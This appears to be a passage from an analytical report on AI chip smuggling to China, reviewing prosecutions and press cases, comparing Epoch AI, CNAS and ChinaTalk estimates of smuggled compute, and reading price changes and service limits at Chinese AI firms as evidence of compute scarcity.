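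Accounts of the Janford Realtor case disagree about what reached China. Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with using Janford as a front for exporting chips. Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, reports that the operation began in 2023 and successfully shipped at least 50 H200s, several batches of H100s and some HP supercomputers. Epoch AI counts only 400 A100s, probably because its database leaves out attempts known to have failed. Epoch AI's lower figure is the better one to use for chips inside China.

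Epoch AI attributes about 1,600 H100s to the case of ALX Solutions, a California company. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). This was probably the ALX case.

Two allegations from Singapore involve more chips, but the counts are less certain. Epoch AI lists about 5,600 H100s worth $140 million for a defendant named Li Ming and about 10,000 worth $250 million for Aperia, a cloud company. Both come to exactly $25,000 per chip, so Epoch AI appears to have calculated the number of chips from the dollar values. The servers in Lui's purchase order cost $35,000 per chip, assuming eight chips per server. At that price, the two cases would involve about 11,000 chips instead of 15,600.

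### Megaspeed's missing chips

The main case in the press is that of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore with data centers in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as a possible diversion to China and assumes 80% of them were B200s, which gives 111,000 H100 equivalents.

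The evidence here, unlike that in the Supermicro indictment, includes no shipment to China. Bloomberg inferred a problem from two totals that could differ for several lawful reasons. Nvidia may have counted before the last deliveries arrived, or missed a warehouse or a site. Megaspeed could have sold servers to other companies in the region. The word "equivalent" suggests that somebody converted counts of servers and racks into a number of chips, and an error in that conversion would change the gap.

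Delays are unlikely to explain all of the missing chips. At Megaspeed's average price of about $34,000 each, they are worth $1.7 billion, and a cloud company earns nothing from chips it hasn't installed. The strongest test would be to match the serial numbers on Megaspeed's invoices with those Nvidia recorded on site, then look elsewhere for the chips Nvidia didn't record. Gigabyte traced the rack found in Shanghai in a similar way. Epoch AI's own model allows for none of Megaspeed's missing chips having been diverted.

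Megaspeed appears to be a separate case from Company-1. Epoch AI notes that press reports name Nvidia and the server maker Aivres as Megaspeed's suppliers, so adding the two cases together probably doesn't count the same chips twice.

### Sellers inside China

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors offering restricted Nvidia chips in online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. Many said they had dozens of chips available each month. In August the New York Times found nearly 100 stores offering restricted chips and spoke to 11. One vendor told the paper that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

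Two newspapers independently found an open market with dozens of sellers, which is good evidence that smuggled chips were easy to buy. Their reports don't show how many were sold, because several shops can advertise the same shipment, and a shop with nothing in stock can take orders and look for a supplier later.

A year later, the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China between April and July 2025, while the US government was blocking H20 sales. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. The newspaper described the B200 as the most sought-after chip and as widely available. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents.

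Many of these may be the same chips as in the Supermicro indictment. The Financial Times repeatedly mentioned Supermicro's products, along with Dell's and Asus's, and the $510 million of servers that prosecutors traced left in the same months. At the usual resale markup of 1.5 to 2 times, those servers would have sold for between $770 million and $1 billion in China. Three weeks of shipments from one scheme could therefore account for most of what the newspaper estimated for three months. Either the newspaper's estimate mainly covered this scheme's servers or it missed a large part of the market. Epoch AI doesn't add the Financial Times figure to its total of known cases, which avoids counting those servers twice.

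### Nvidia's denials and the officials' claims

Jensen Huang denied in 2025 that there was evidence of diversion, but Nvidia has since argued that smuggling isn't worthwhile. In November 2025, after the Janford charges, a spokesman said smuggling was "extremely difficult and risky" because data centers are "massive and complex systems". After Lui's arrest in October 2026, a spokesperson called smuggling "a losing proposition" and said the company's work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions, according to Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*.

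Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, described a much larger trade when prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges, saying that schemes like this one "generate billions of dollars in ill-gotten gains". His statement adds little to the indictment, because the Supermicro case is the only American prosecution described here that reaches $1 billion. But the indictment makes it hard to believe the figure of about 25,000 restricted chips that two Biden administration officials gave Bloomberg in July 2025. If prosecutors are right, one group had delivered about 16,000 in three weeks that spring.

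### The known total

The table lists the cases Epoch AI counted. Its totals differ slightly from the sums of the rows because many figures are rounded.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Value | Dates, evidence and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | $2.5 billion | 2024–2025; one guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | $1.7 billion | 2023–2025; press investigation |
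| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | $250 million | Allegations in Singapore |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | $140 million | Allegations in Singapore |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 | $180 million | Press report |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 | $120 million (resale) | Press report |
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 | $50 million | Press report |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Part of $160 million | October 2024 to May 2025; guilty pleas |
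| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 | Not given | Probably one prison sentence, June 2026 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | Not given | From 2023; four people charged in November 2025 |
| Two small sellers | 66 | 21 | Not given | Press reports |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | | |

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 83% of the chips and 89% of the computing power. Their share of the computing power is larger because Epoch AI assumes they involved many B200s, while most of the other cases involved H100s or A100s. The total depends mainly on how much of these two cases one accepts. Counting only the $510 million of the Supermicro case that the indictment explicitly traces to China would reduce the total to about 170,000 H100e. Leaving out Megaspeed as well would reduce it to about 59,000.

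That lowest figure is too low an estimate of what the known schemes delivered, since prosecutors allege that most of Company-1's servers went to China and one participant has admitted his part in the conspiracy. Counting half of the $2.5 billion and still excluding Megaspeed gives about 100,000 H100e. The full 282,000 is reasonable as a total of allegations, which is how Epoch AI describes it. Epoch AI cites a plea agreement only for Hao Global's 1,776 chips, which make up less than 1% of the total.

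The count also leaves out cases that became public after Epoch AI published it in April 2026. At the price in Lui's purchase order, his $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s, enough to raise the total by 3%. The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, but prosecutors didn't charge him until September 2026, so more smuggling from those years may still come to light.

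## From known cases to an estimate of all smuggled chips

The 157,000 chips in known cases are only those whose smuggling was discovered. Three groups have tried to estimate the total, first the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and later ChinaTalk and Epoch AI. All three use Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives each uncertain input, such as the number of sellers, a range of plausible values, and a computer picks a random value from each range and calculates the total. After many repetitions (ChinaTalk ran 200,000), the middle result is the median estimate, and the range containing the middle 90% of results is the 90% interval.

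### Sellers multiplied by sales

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated smuggling in 2024 for CNAS. Their main calculation concerns shell companies that buy small batches abroad and sell them in China:

Smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller per month × 12

The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers. Some of them might have had no chips or run several shops, and other sellers might not have advertised, so Grunewald and Fist used a range of 38 to 150, roughly half to double that number. They assumed that each sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month on average. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month, which gives 117,000 chips for the year. The low ends give about 8,000 and the high ends 1.8 million.

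The sales volume is the much weaker input. Grunewald and Fist tallied press reports and found an average of about 200 chips per seller per year, the bottom of the range they used. Seventy-five sellers at that rate would have sold only 15,000 chips. The rest of their range is higher because reporters had found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the largest operations might have avoided reporters. That judgment is reasonable, but most of their estimate depends on it.

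Grunewald and Fist also modeled a second route, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips in bulk and divert some of them. They assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99%. The middle values give about 65,000 chips. They put a 75% chance on small sellers being the only major route, 20% on both routes operating, and 5% on the whole framework being wrong. Their combined estimate had a median of about 140,000 chips, with a 90% interval from roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

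Later cases suggest that bulk buyers deserved more weight in the estimate. Company-1 and Megaspeed, the buyers in the two largest known cases, both ordered in bulk, though much of their alleged diversion may have happened in 2025.

As a rough check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If the other listings had similar stock, the total would be about 98,000 chips. They called the data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings were likely fake. The total also reflects stock on one day rather than sales over a year.

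### ChinaTalk's extension to 2025

ChinaTalk counted the 140,000 chips for 2024 as 140,000 H100e and ran a similar simulation for 2025. The simulation gave a median of 312,000 H100e, with an interval from 176,000 to 565,000, which brought the total for the two years to 452,000. Counting each 2024 chip as one H100e is probably too high, because Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third of them were weaker A100s. Epoch AI converts their estimate to 103,000 H100e, which would lower ChinaTalk's total to 415,000.

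ChinaTalk's interval for the total, 193,500 to 1.345 million, runs from the sum of the two years' low ends to the sum of their high ends. That makes it somewhat too wide, even though the two years probably share some error because ChinaTalk modeled its 2025 estimate on the CNAS method.

Before the Supermicro indictment, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e. After the indictment, ChinaTalk raised the minimum amount of smuggling in the simulation, and the median rose by 30%. A new case doesn't always justify a higher estimate, because a model of undetected smuggling already allows for schemes that nobody has found. But the Supermicro case was a good reason to revise ChinaTalk's estimate, because the press reports behind the model mostly described sellers who handled a few hundred chips at a time.

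### Epoch AI's diversion estimate

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain abroad (diversion) and reach a user in China (resale), so counts of the two should agree. The diversion estimate starts from known cases:

Smuggled compute = known cases × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

The known cases total 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that 50–100% of the Supermicro servers and 0–100% of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. The midpoints of those ranges give about 106,000 H100e from Supermicro and 55,000 from Megaspeed, and the other cases add about 30,000. Epoch AI then reduces the total by about a fifth to account for false or exaggerated allegations, which leaves 153,000.

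The detection rate is the share of smuggled chips that appears in known cases. The table divides three versions of the known total by different detection rates. The last column leaves out Megaspeed and counts only the Supermicro servers that prosecutors explicitly traced to China.

| Detection rate | All allegations (282,000 H100e) | After discounts (153,000) | Traced Supermicro servers, no Megaspeed (59,000) |
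|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million | 590,000 |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 | 240,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 | 98,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 | 74,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation gave a median of about 530,000 H100e, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The middle column is slightly higher than that median because it uses midpoints, which only approximate a simulation.

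At a detection rate of 25%, the middle column leaves about 460,000 H100e undetected, equal to three more schemes the size of Company-1's entire $2.5 billion order. At 10%, the undetected chips would equal almost ten such schemes. Three seems believable, especially since many smaller operations could add up to the same amount. It is much harder to believe that about $25 billion of servers disappeared without leading to a public case.

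Epoch AI's list of cases leaves out theft, which looks like a minor omission. Infobae's *Un tercio de la IA de China funcionaría con chips* (2026) reports that the logistics security firm Overhaul had counted more than $150 million of AI equipment lost in transit in 2026. At $30,000 per chip, that is about 5,000 chips, and nobody knows how many went to China.

### Where the detection rate comes from

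Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI chose a median estimate of 25%, partly because of evidence that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It considers these crimes better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smugglers also falsify company records and catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments.

The comparison could understate or overstate the share of smuggled chips that is publicly known. A rate for fraud may describe the share of offenders caught, while the model's input is the share of chips found. Large schemes are easier to notice, so investigators could miss most smugglers and still find most of the chips. But cases also take years to surface. The Justice Department announced Greg Lui's arrest only in October 2026, over alleged shipments from 2023 and 2024. The share of 2025's smuggling that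 was public by April 2026 may therefore have been well below its eventual level.

Luck also affects which cases become known. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports that, during a drug investigation, Taiwanese authorities found a scheme to export 130 servers, 74 of which reached China. That they found it by accident is some evidence that other schemes go unnoticed.

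Epoch AI's report gives a range of 10% to 80% for the rate in its main text, with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The footnote probably describes what the simulation used, because 24.5% is the geometric mean of 10% and 60%, while the geometric mean of 10% and 80% is 28%. The discrepancy hardly affects the median, but it matters more for the low end of the estimated total, since a rate of 80% gives a total one-quarter lower than a rate of 60%.

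When a new case of ordinary size comes to light, anyone updating the model should mostly raise the detection rate rather than the estimated total. If the rate stayed at 25%, Lui's alleged shipments of about 8,500 H100e would add about 27,000 H100e to the total after the discount for accuracy, even though the model had already allowed for undiscovered schemes of that kind. The estimate for 2024 would then keep rising for years as old cases were discovered.

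Nvidia's public position amounts to assuming that almost all smuggling is detected. In October 2026, a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*) that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of its products, with "tens of millions" in service in approved countries. If that meant 30 million, half a percent would be 150,000, close to Epoch AI's count of known chips. Nvidia's percentage and Epoch AI's much larger estimate of all smuggled chips can both be right, because Nvidia's percentage covers only cases that reached court.

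### The resale estimate

To estimate resales, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by sales per seller, as Grunewald and Fist had done. It kept their range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and widened it to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It also kept their range for sales per seller, except between April and July 2025, when the US government was blocking H20 sales to China. For those months, it raised the maximum to an annual rate of 40,000 chips per seller to accommodate Gate of the Era, whose reported sales in that period come to about 9,600 chips at Epoch AI's conversion rate, or 38,000 a year.

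Some Chinese companies may arrange smuggling without a dealer, so Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips (range 57% to 96%) and scales its total up accordingly. The result is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The width of that interval depends partly on how closely the model assumes sellers' sales move together. If it draws one average sales figure for the whole market, all sellers are large or all are small, and the range becomes very wide. If it draws a separate figure for each seller, the highs and lows mostly cancel and the range becomes too narrow. Epoch AI chose a sensible compromise in which sellers share the market's ups and downs but also differ from each other. However, there are no sales data to show how closely real sellers' sales move together.

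The method may also count some chips twice. Grunewald and Fist note that most sellers interviewed by reporters worked with several distributors. If one dealer sells a server to another, who sells it to a data center, adding up their sales counts the same chips twice. Epoch AI doesn't list a correction for this.

### How much the agreement is worth

The closeness of the two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, is only limited support for either estimate. The press cases that appear on both lists make up just 3% of the known total, but the Financial Times figures behind the resale estimate may describe many of the same servers as the Supermicro indictment, which dominates the diversion estimate. The top of each interval is also nine or ten times the bottom, so the intervals would have overlapped even if one median had been three times the other.

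Agreement among the three groups is even weaker evidence, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took the main inputs to its resale estimate from CNAS too. The table gives Epoch AI's comparison of the medians for each year.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2024 | H100e, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist (2024), ChinaTalk (2025) | 136,000 | 216,000 | 103,000 | 312,000 |
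| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's figures are higher partly because it assumes better chips. It treats about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 as Blackwells, so its average chip that year counts as 1.7 H100e, compared with 1.4 in ChinaTalk's estimate. The indictment and the Financial Times both support the assumption that a large share were Blackwells, but neither gives a breakdown for the whole market.

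Epoch AI combined its two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. This produced the widely quoted median of 660,000 H100e, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to the resale estimate, even though diversion had more weight, because an extremely high draw raises an average more than an extremely low one reduces it. The bottom of the interval is higher than the bottom of either estimate (180,000 and 230,000) because a low draw from one is usually averaged with a higher draw from the other.

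Averaging makes sense if the two methods' errors are independent and tend to cancel, but it hides the problem if one method is simply wrong. A more cautious approach would pick one of the two methods at random in each run of the simulation. Whatever the odds of picking each method, the median would then fall between 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, the low end between 180,000 and 230,000, and the high end between 1.6 and 2.3 million. An estimate of about 600,000 H100e, with an interval from 200,000 to 2 million, is therefore easier to defend than the published one.

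Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, but its own diversion estimate doesn't support that much confidence. Fitting a standard skewed curve to that estimate's published interval gives nearly a one-in-five chance that the total is below 300,000.

### Later claims and the outlook for 2026

None of the three models covers 2026. In October, Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* cited Bloomberg's report that US officials believed China had obtained more than 115,000 restricted chips. That minimum is far above the 25,000 that two former officials estimated in 2025, but it is consistent with all three models.

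SemiAnalysis gave a much larger figure in November. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, not counting chips designed for the Chinese market, and said the Commerce Department had reached a similar conclusion. SemiAnalysis didn't give the number of chips, but Tom's Hardware divided the total power by each chip's own power rating and got 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s, equivalent to between 2.1 and 3.75 million H100s.

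That conversion probably gives too many chips, because complete servers and their networks need about twice as much power as the AI chips alone. If SemiAnalysis meant the power of all the computing equipment, 1.5 gigawatts would correspond to about 1.1 million H200s or 750,000 B200s, which is 1.1 to 1.9 million H100e. The lower part of that range is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate plus another year of smuggling. Without a breakdown by chip and date, the figure can't replace Epoch AI's estimate, but it is a reason to take the upper half of the estimate's interval seriously.

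Tom's Hardware also mentions a report that about 240,000 chips reached China through an executive linked to Megaspeed. That is well above the 136,000 chips Bloomberg found the company had imported by November 2025, so the higher figure needs much better evidence before anyone adds it to a total.

If smuggling continued at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 rate, the total would reach about 1.1 million H100e by the end of 2026. Epoch AI made no forecast. It noted that recent arrests and looser export rules might reduce smuggling, though it was unclear how many chips China would get legally. Nvidia ended up delivering few, so buyers still had a strong reason to seek other sources.

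Past forecasts give little reason to trust a projection like this. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later estimate for 2024 was eleven times that number.

The new US licensing rule for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil came in November 2026, too late to change that year's total much. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk in *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that the rule was a real step forward, but that he expected smugglers to move to other countries.

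### What would narrow the range

Court outcomes would help with the known cases. Liaw's trial might establish whether half or all of Company-1's servers reached China, which makes a difference of about 230,000 H100e to the diversion estimate at a detection rate of 25%. For Megaspeed, the difference between none and all of the missing chips reaching China is about 355,000 H100e. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports an allegation that servers Megaspeed acquired ended up at a technology company in Shanghai. If that is true, the number for Megaspeed isn't zero. But even perfect information about these cases would leave the detection rate unknown.

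The best way to measure that rate would be to start with smuggled chips found in China and trace them back. If investigators traced 100 separate shipments by serial number and 25 came from known schemes, the detection rate would be about 25%. Gigabyte has traced one rack found in Shanghai. Other samples could come from public purchasing records and network scans. Tom's Hardware reported that C4ADS found records of Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also reported that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300s on China Telecom's network through exposed Nvidia monitoring software, though Lava couldn't tell where the chips were. Both samples would come from outside the prosecutions, but neither would be random. A network scan, for example, finds only poorly secured machines.

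Location checks could measure future smuggling more directly. Grunewald and Fist propose having each chip exchange signals with trusted servers at known locations. Signals take time to travel, so a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, without revealing what it is computing. Owners outside China would have to pass the check regularly. The number of chips that stopped responding would be an upper limit on smuggling, because some would be broken or switched off. Nvidia said it was developing a location tool, but had not released it by October 2026.

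Grunewald and Fist also want owners who transfer more than 100 advanced chips abroad in any three-month period to report the transfers within about a month, with serial numbers and the new owner's address. The November rule may supply some of this information. According to Mint's *Nvidia chip row*, companies with US headquarters must meet reporting requirements to be exempt from the new licences.

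Audits of buyers would be more useful if they checked for enough electricity to run the servers as well as for the servers themselves. Officials told Bloomberg that Company-1 lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data center space its servers needed, and Engadget notes that all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers. Comparing the servers' power needs with the available capacity could have raised suspicion before anyone visited a warehouse. Visits can be unreliable because Nvidia and Supermicro often leave them to local salespeople, who have an interest in the sale, according to GZERO Media. Independent inspectors who switched the servers on would have discovered the replicas.

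Analysts have so far found very little smuggling by searching trade data for named chips. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that C4ADS found 50 shipments. These held roughly 500 chips, or 0.1% of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered. The gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records, which could represent up to 180,000 H100 equivalents, is a better cross-check because it doesn't depend on seller counts or a detection rate. Similar comparisons for Thailand, Singapore and Hong Kong would show whether other routes have gaps of the same size.

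## Shortages and usage as evidence of scarcity

When Chinese AI companies run short of computing power, they sometimes stop accepting new customers, limit free users, charge more at busy times or tell investors that they can't get enough chips. These signs are easy to date, and they show that a company lacked compute for something it wanted to do. They are much weaker evidence that China's compute stock is small, because a surge in demand, a lack of one type of chip or very low prices can produce the same signs.

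### Surges in demand

Moonshot AI suspended new subscriptions on 19 July 2026, within days of releasing Kimi K3. The company said demand over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached its capacity, as AP (2026) reported. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AP that Moonshot didn't have enough chips for the surge, but that the main reason was probably that it hadn't foreseen K3's popularity. K3 also needs a lot of computing power to run, with nearly three times as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3.

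The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) reported that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models. It also quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who expected Moonshot to need billions of dollars' worth of chips and energy to serve K3 to millions of monthly users. Training K3 may have taken the equivalent of only about 12,000 H800s for two months. A developer can therefore have enough chips to train a leading model but far too few to serve everyone who wants to use it.

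DeepSeek had a similar surge in early 2025, after R1 made it famous. *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (Reuters, 2025) reports that the company stopped selling credits for its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, and blamed a lack of server resources. Sales resumed after nearly three weeks, though a DeepSeek representative warned that capacity would remain tight during the day, according to The Japan Times (2025). SemiAnalysis believed at the time that DeepSeek and its parent fund had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. Even if the true number was half that, DeepSeek ran short despite having access to tens of thousands of chips.

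### Prices and quotas

Price changes are harder to interpret than suspended sales. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for the Pro version as for Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek makes permanent 75% cut in V4-Pro AI model prices* (2026). It expected Pro prices to fall sharply once Huawei shipped large numbers of Ascend 950 systems in the second half of the year. The table shows how prices actually changed, including a later 75% cut to Pro prices. The April price for new input is calculated from that cut. Cached input is text DeepSeek has already processed and stored.

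| V4-Pro price, yuan per million tokens | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch, April 2026 | 0.1 | 12 | 24 |
| After the cut made permanent in May | 0.025 | 3 | 6 |
| Peak hours from 17 August | 0.3 | 9 | 27 |
| Other hours from 17 August | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Prices fell before the Huawei systems were due and rose after shipments should have begun. DeepSeek didn't disclose whether extra Huawei chips had allowed the May cut. Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization* puts the August increase over May prices at 350% for output at peak hours, but this only returned output to slightly above its launch price. Price is a poor measure of supply here, since it would imply that DeepSeek's compute quadrupled in the spring and shrank again in the summer.

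The difference between peak and off-peak prices is more informative. DeepSeek said it was changing its prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Increases Prices For AI Services By Multiple Times* (2026). Peak hours run from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time. The Standard's *DeepSeek applies off-peak API pricing on weekends, slashing bills by half* reported that DeepSeek later exempted weekends, partly to balance the load on its computers. That leaves 35 peak hours in a 168-hour week. DeepSeek apparently expects spare capacity for much of the remaining time, so its shortage depends on the hour as well as on the number of chips.

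Low prices also create some of the demand that companies struggle to meet. The developer platform OpenCode processed 8 trillion tokens with V4-Flash on 1 August 2026, including 5 trillion from free tiers, according to City News Service's *DeepSeek Hikes API Price Amid Rising Demand, Seeks US$7.4b Funding*. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly believed that even doubling prices would hardly reduce usage. He may be right about paying customers, but free usage would probably fall if those users were charged.

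DeepSeek's own app is free, so the company can't use price to limit demand there. On 15 November 2026 users began reporting new restrictions, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026). Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that some reached a daily limit after less than two hours. DeepSeek also cut the longest single input to about 40,000 characters and stopped supporting long conversations after a week of inactivity. It hasn't explained the policy. Its notices attributed the limits to busy servers, but a developer had already found quota-management code in the website, and DeepSeek may be preparing to sell subscriptions. The restrictions appeared a day before Washington announced its rule on remote access to Nvidia chips, so the rule probably didn't cause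 them.

Price increases at several companies at once are better evidence of scarcity than an increase at one, because a single firm's poor planning can't explain them. The Standard reports that Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud, Baidu's cloud business and Zhipu (Z.ai) all raised prices in 2026, Zhipu three times. Morgan Stanley's average output price for eight Chinese developers rose from 12.2 yuan per million tokens in the first quarter of 2025 to 21.9 in the second quarter of 2026, though some of that increase may come from larger models that cost more to run.

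### Shortages of particular chips

Tencent's accounts show how a chip shortage can reduce spending. Its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2025 was 13.0 billion yuan, down 24% from a year earlier, according to Tencent (2025). Executives said at the time that chip shortages were holding back the cloud business, because Tencent was keeping AI chips for its own use instead of renting them out. Without that explanation, the fall in spending could be taken to mean that Tencent had less need for computers.

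A year later, quarterly spending had risen more than sixfold to 81.4 billion yuan. Reuters' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* quoted the chief executive, Pony Ma, as saying cloud growth had accelerated partly because Tencent had allocated more compute to customers. That suggests the shortage had eased, at least for some kinds of work.

Some of the money was for compute that Tencent hadn't yet received. Its free cash flow was negative 69.1 billion yuan but would have been positive 16.9 billion without prepayments for compute, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). The prepayments came to about 86 billion yuan, more than the quarter's capital expenditure. Buyers often pay in advance when they fear a shortage. Analysts who converted all this spending into installed chips would count many of them too early.

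The same earnings call showed why a company can have enough chips to run models but too few to train them. Chief strategy officer James Mitchell said Tencent's cloud business mostly ran finished models, for which it needed a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. President Martin Lau said the new US restrictions would probably slow development of Tencent's next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. Executives also said that Tencent's usable compute, whether rented or in its own data centers, had fallen in the short term, as Gao reported. A national total in H100e would not show this difference, because it adds the chips Tencent can use for training to those it uses only for serving.

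DeepSeek described a similar problem when it released V4, saying it expected the model's throughput to remain limited until Huawei shipped its new systems at scale, according to the South China Morning Post. Those shipments were due in the second half of 2026, and in October *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) still said that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

Liang told investors that computing power was DeepSeek's biggest constraint, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. He said in the same meeting that DeepSeek had achieved results comparable to leading American companies' with about one-twentieth of their compute, according to EFE's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha* ("DeepSeek's founder points to access to computing as the biggest gap"). If that ratio and his figure of 20,000 H-series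 equivalents are right, the American companies have around 400,000. He was raising money to buy more hardware, which gave him a reason to stress the gap.

In May 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might need to spend more on compute over five years than the $55.9 billion it had planned for three, and that it might rent some of that compute (Avcioglu 2026, *Alibaba core profit plunges 84% on AI, e-commerce investments*). Rent would count as an operating expense, so Alibaba's capital spending could understate how much compute it was adding.

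In November Wu said that domestic computing power was developing faster than expected, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). But *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter article, reported that Wu warned growth in Alibaba's AI cloud business might slow from 53% to between 30% and 45% until more of the company's own chips shipped. Both statements can be true, because a business that grows by 30% a year while short of chips is probably still adding a lot of them.

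ByteDance isn't listed and doesn't hold public earnings calls, so outsiders have less information about it. In March 2024 Tweak.dk's *Kina tilbyder AI-kuponer til start-ups* ("China offers AI vouchers to start-ups") reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were restricting rentals of Nvidia chips and reserving most of them for themselves and important customers. Start-ups faced a shortage partly because the largest companies were holding on to chips they already had.

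### Idle data centers

While start-ups struggled to rent Nvidia chips, local governments and state-owned investors were building data centers they couldn't always fill, as CAICT and ServerNews have reported. According to Tweak.dk, at least 17 cities had promised AI companies vouchers for data center time by March 2024, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. The cities were responding to rising costs, so the vouchers don't prove that the centers were empty. But subsidizing customers makes little sense where every chip is already in use.

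Some centers can sit idle while companies are overloaded because compute is hard to move between users. A state center may have older or mixed chips, run software that a developer's model doesn't support, or have too few chips in one place for a large training run. Idle chips still count toward China's compute stock, but they didn't help Moonshot's customers in July.

Nobody has published a reliable count of idle AI chips, and the official utilization rate doesn't separate them from ordinary computers.

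### Shortages at American companies

American companies have had the same shortages despite having much more hardware. OpenAI paused new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions in November 2023 because demand had exceeded its capacity, much as Moonshot did with K3. It also limited image generation in March 2025 after a new feature was unexpectedly popular. Epoch AI estimates that about seven times as much AI compute has been added in the United States as in China since 2022. Five American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier during these shortages, held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

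In August 2026, as DeepSeek raised its prices, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% and Anthropic launched Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, according to Global Times. This could mean that compute was scarcer in China, but the American companies also had more room to cut prices and were losing customers to cheaper Chinese models. DeepSeek's new peak price for V4-Pro output was $3.96 per million tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5.

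### ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate

ChinaTalk published a demand-side estimate a day after its count of chip supplies. It added up the work that Chinese AI systems do and calculated how many chips that work needs.

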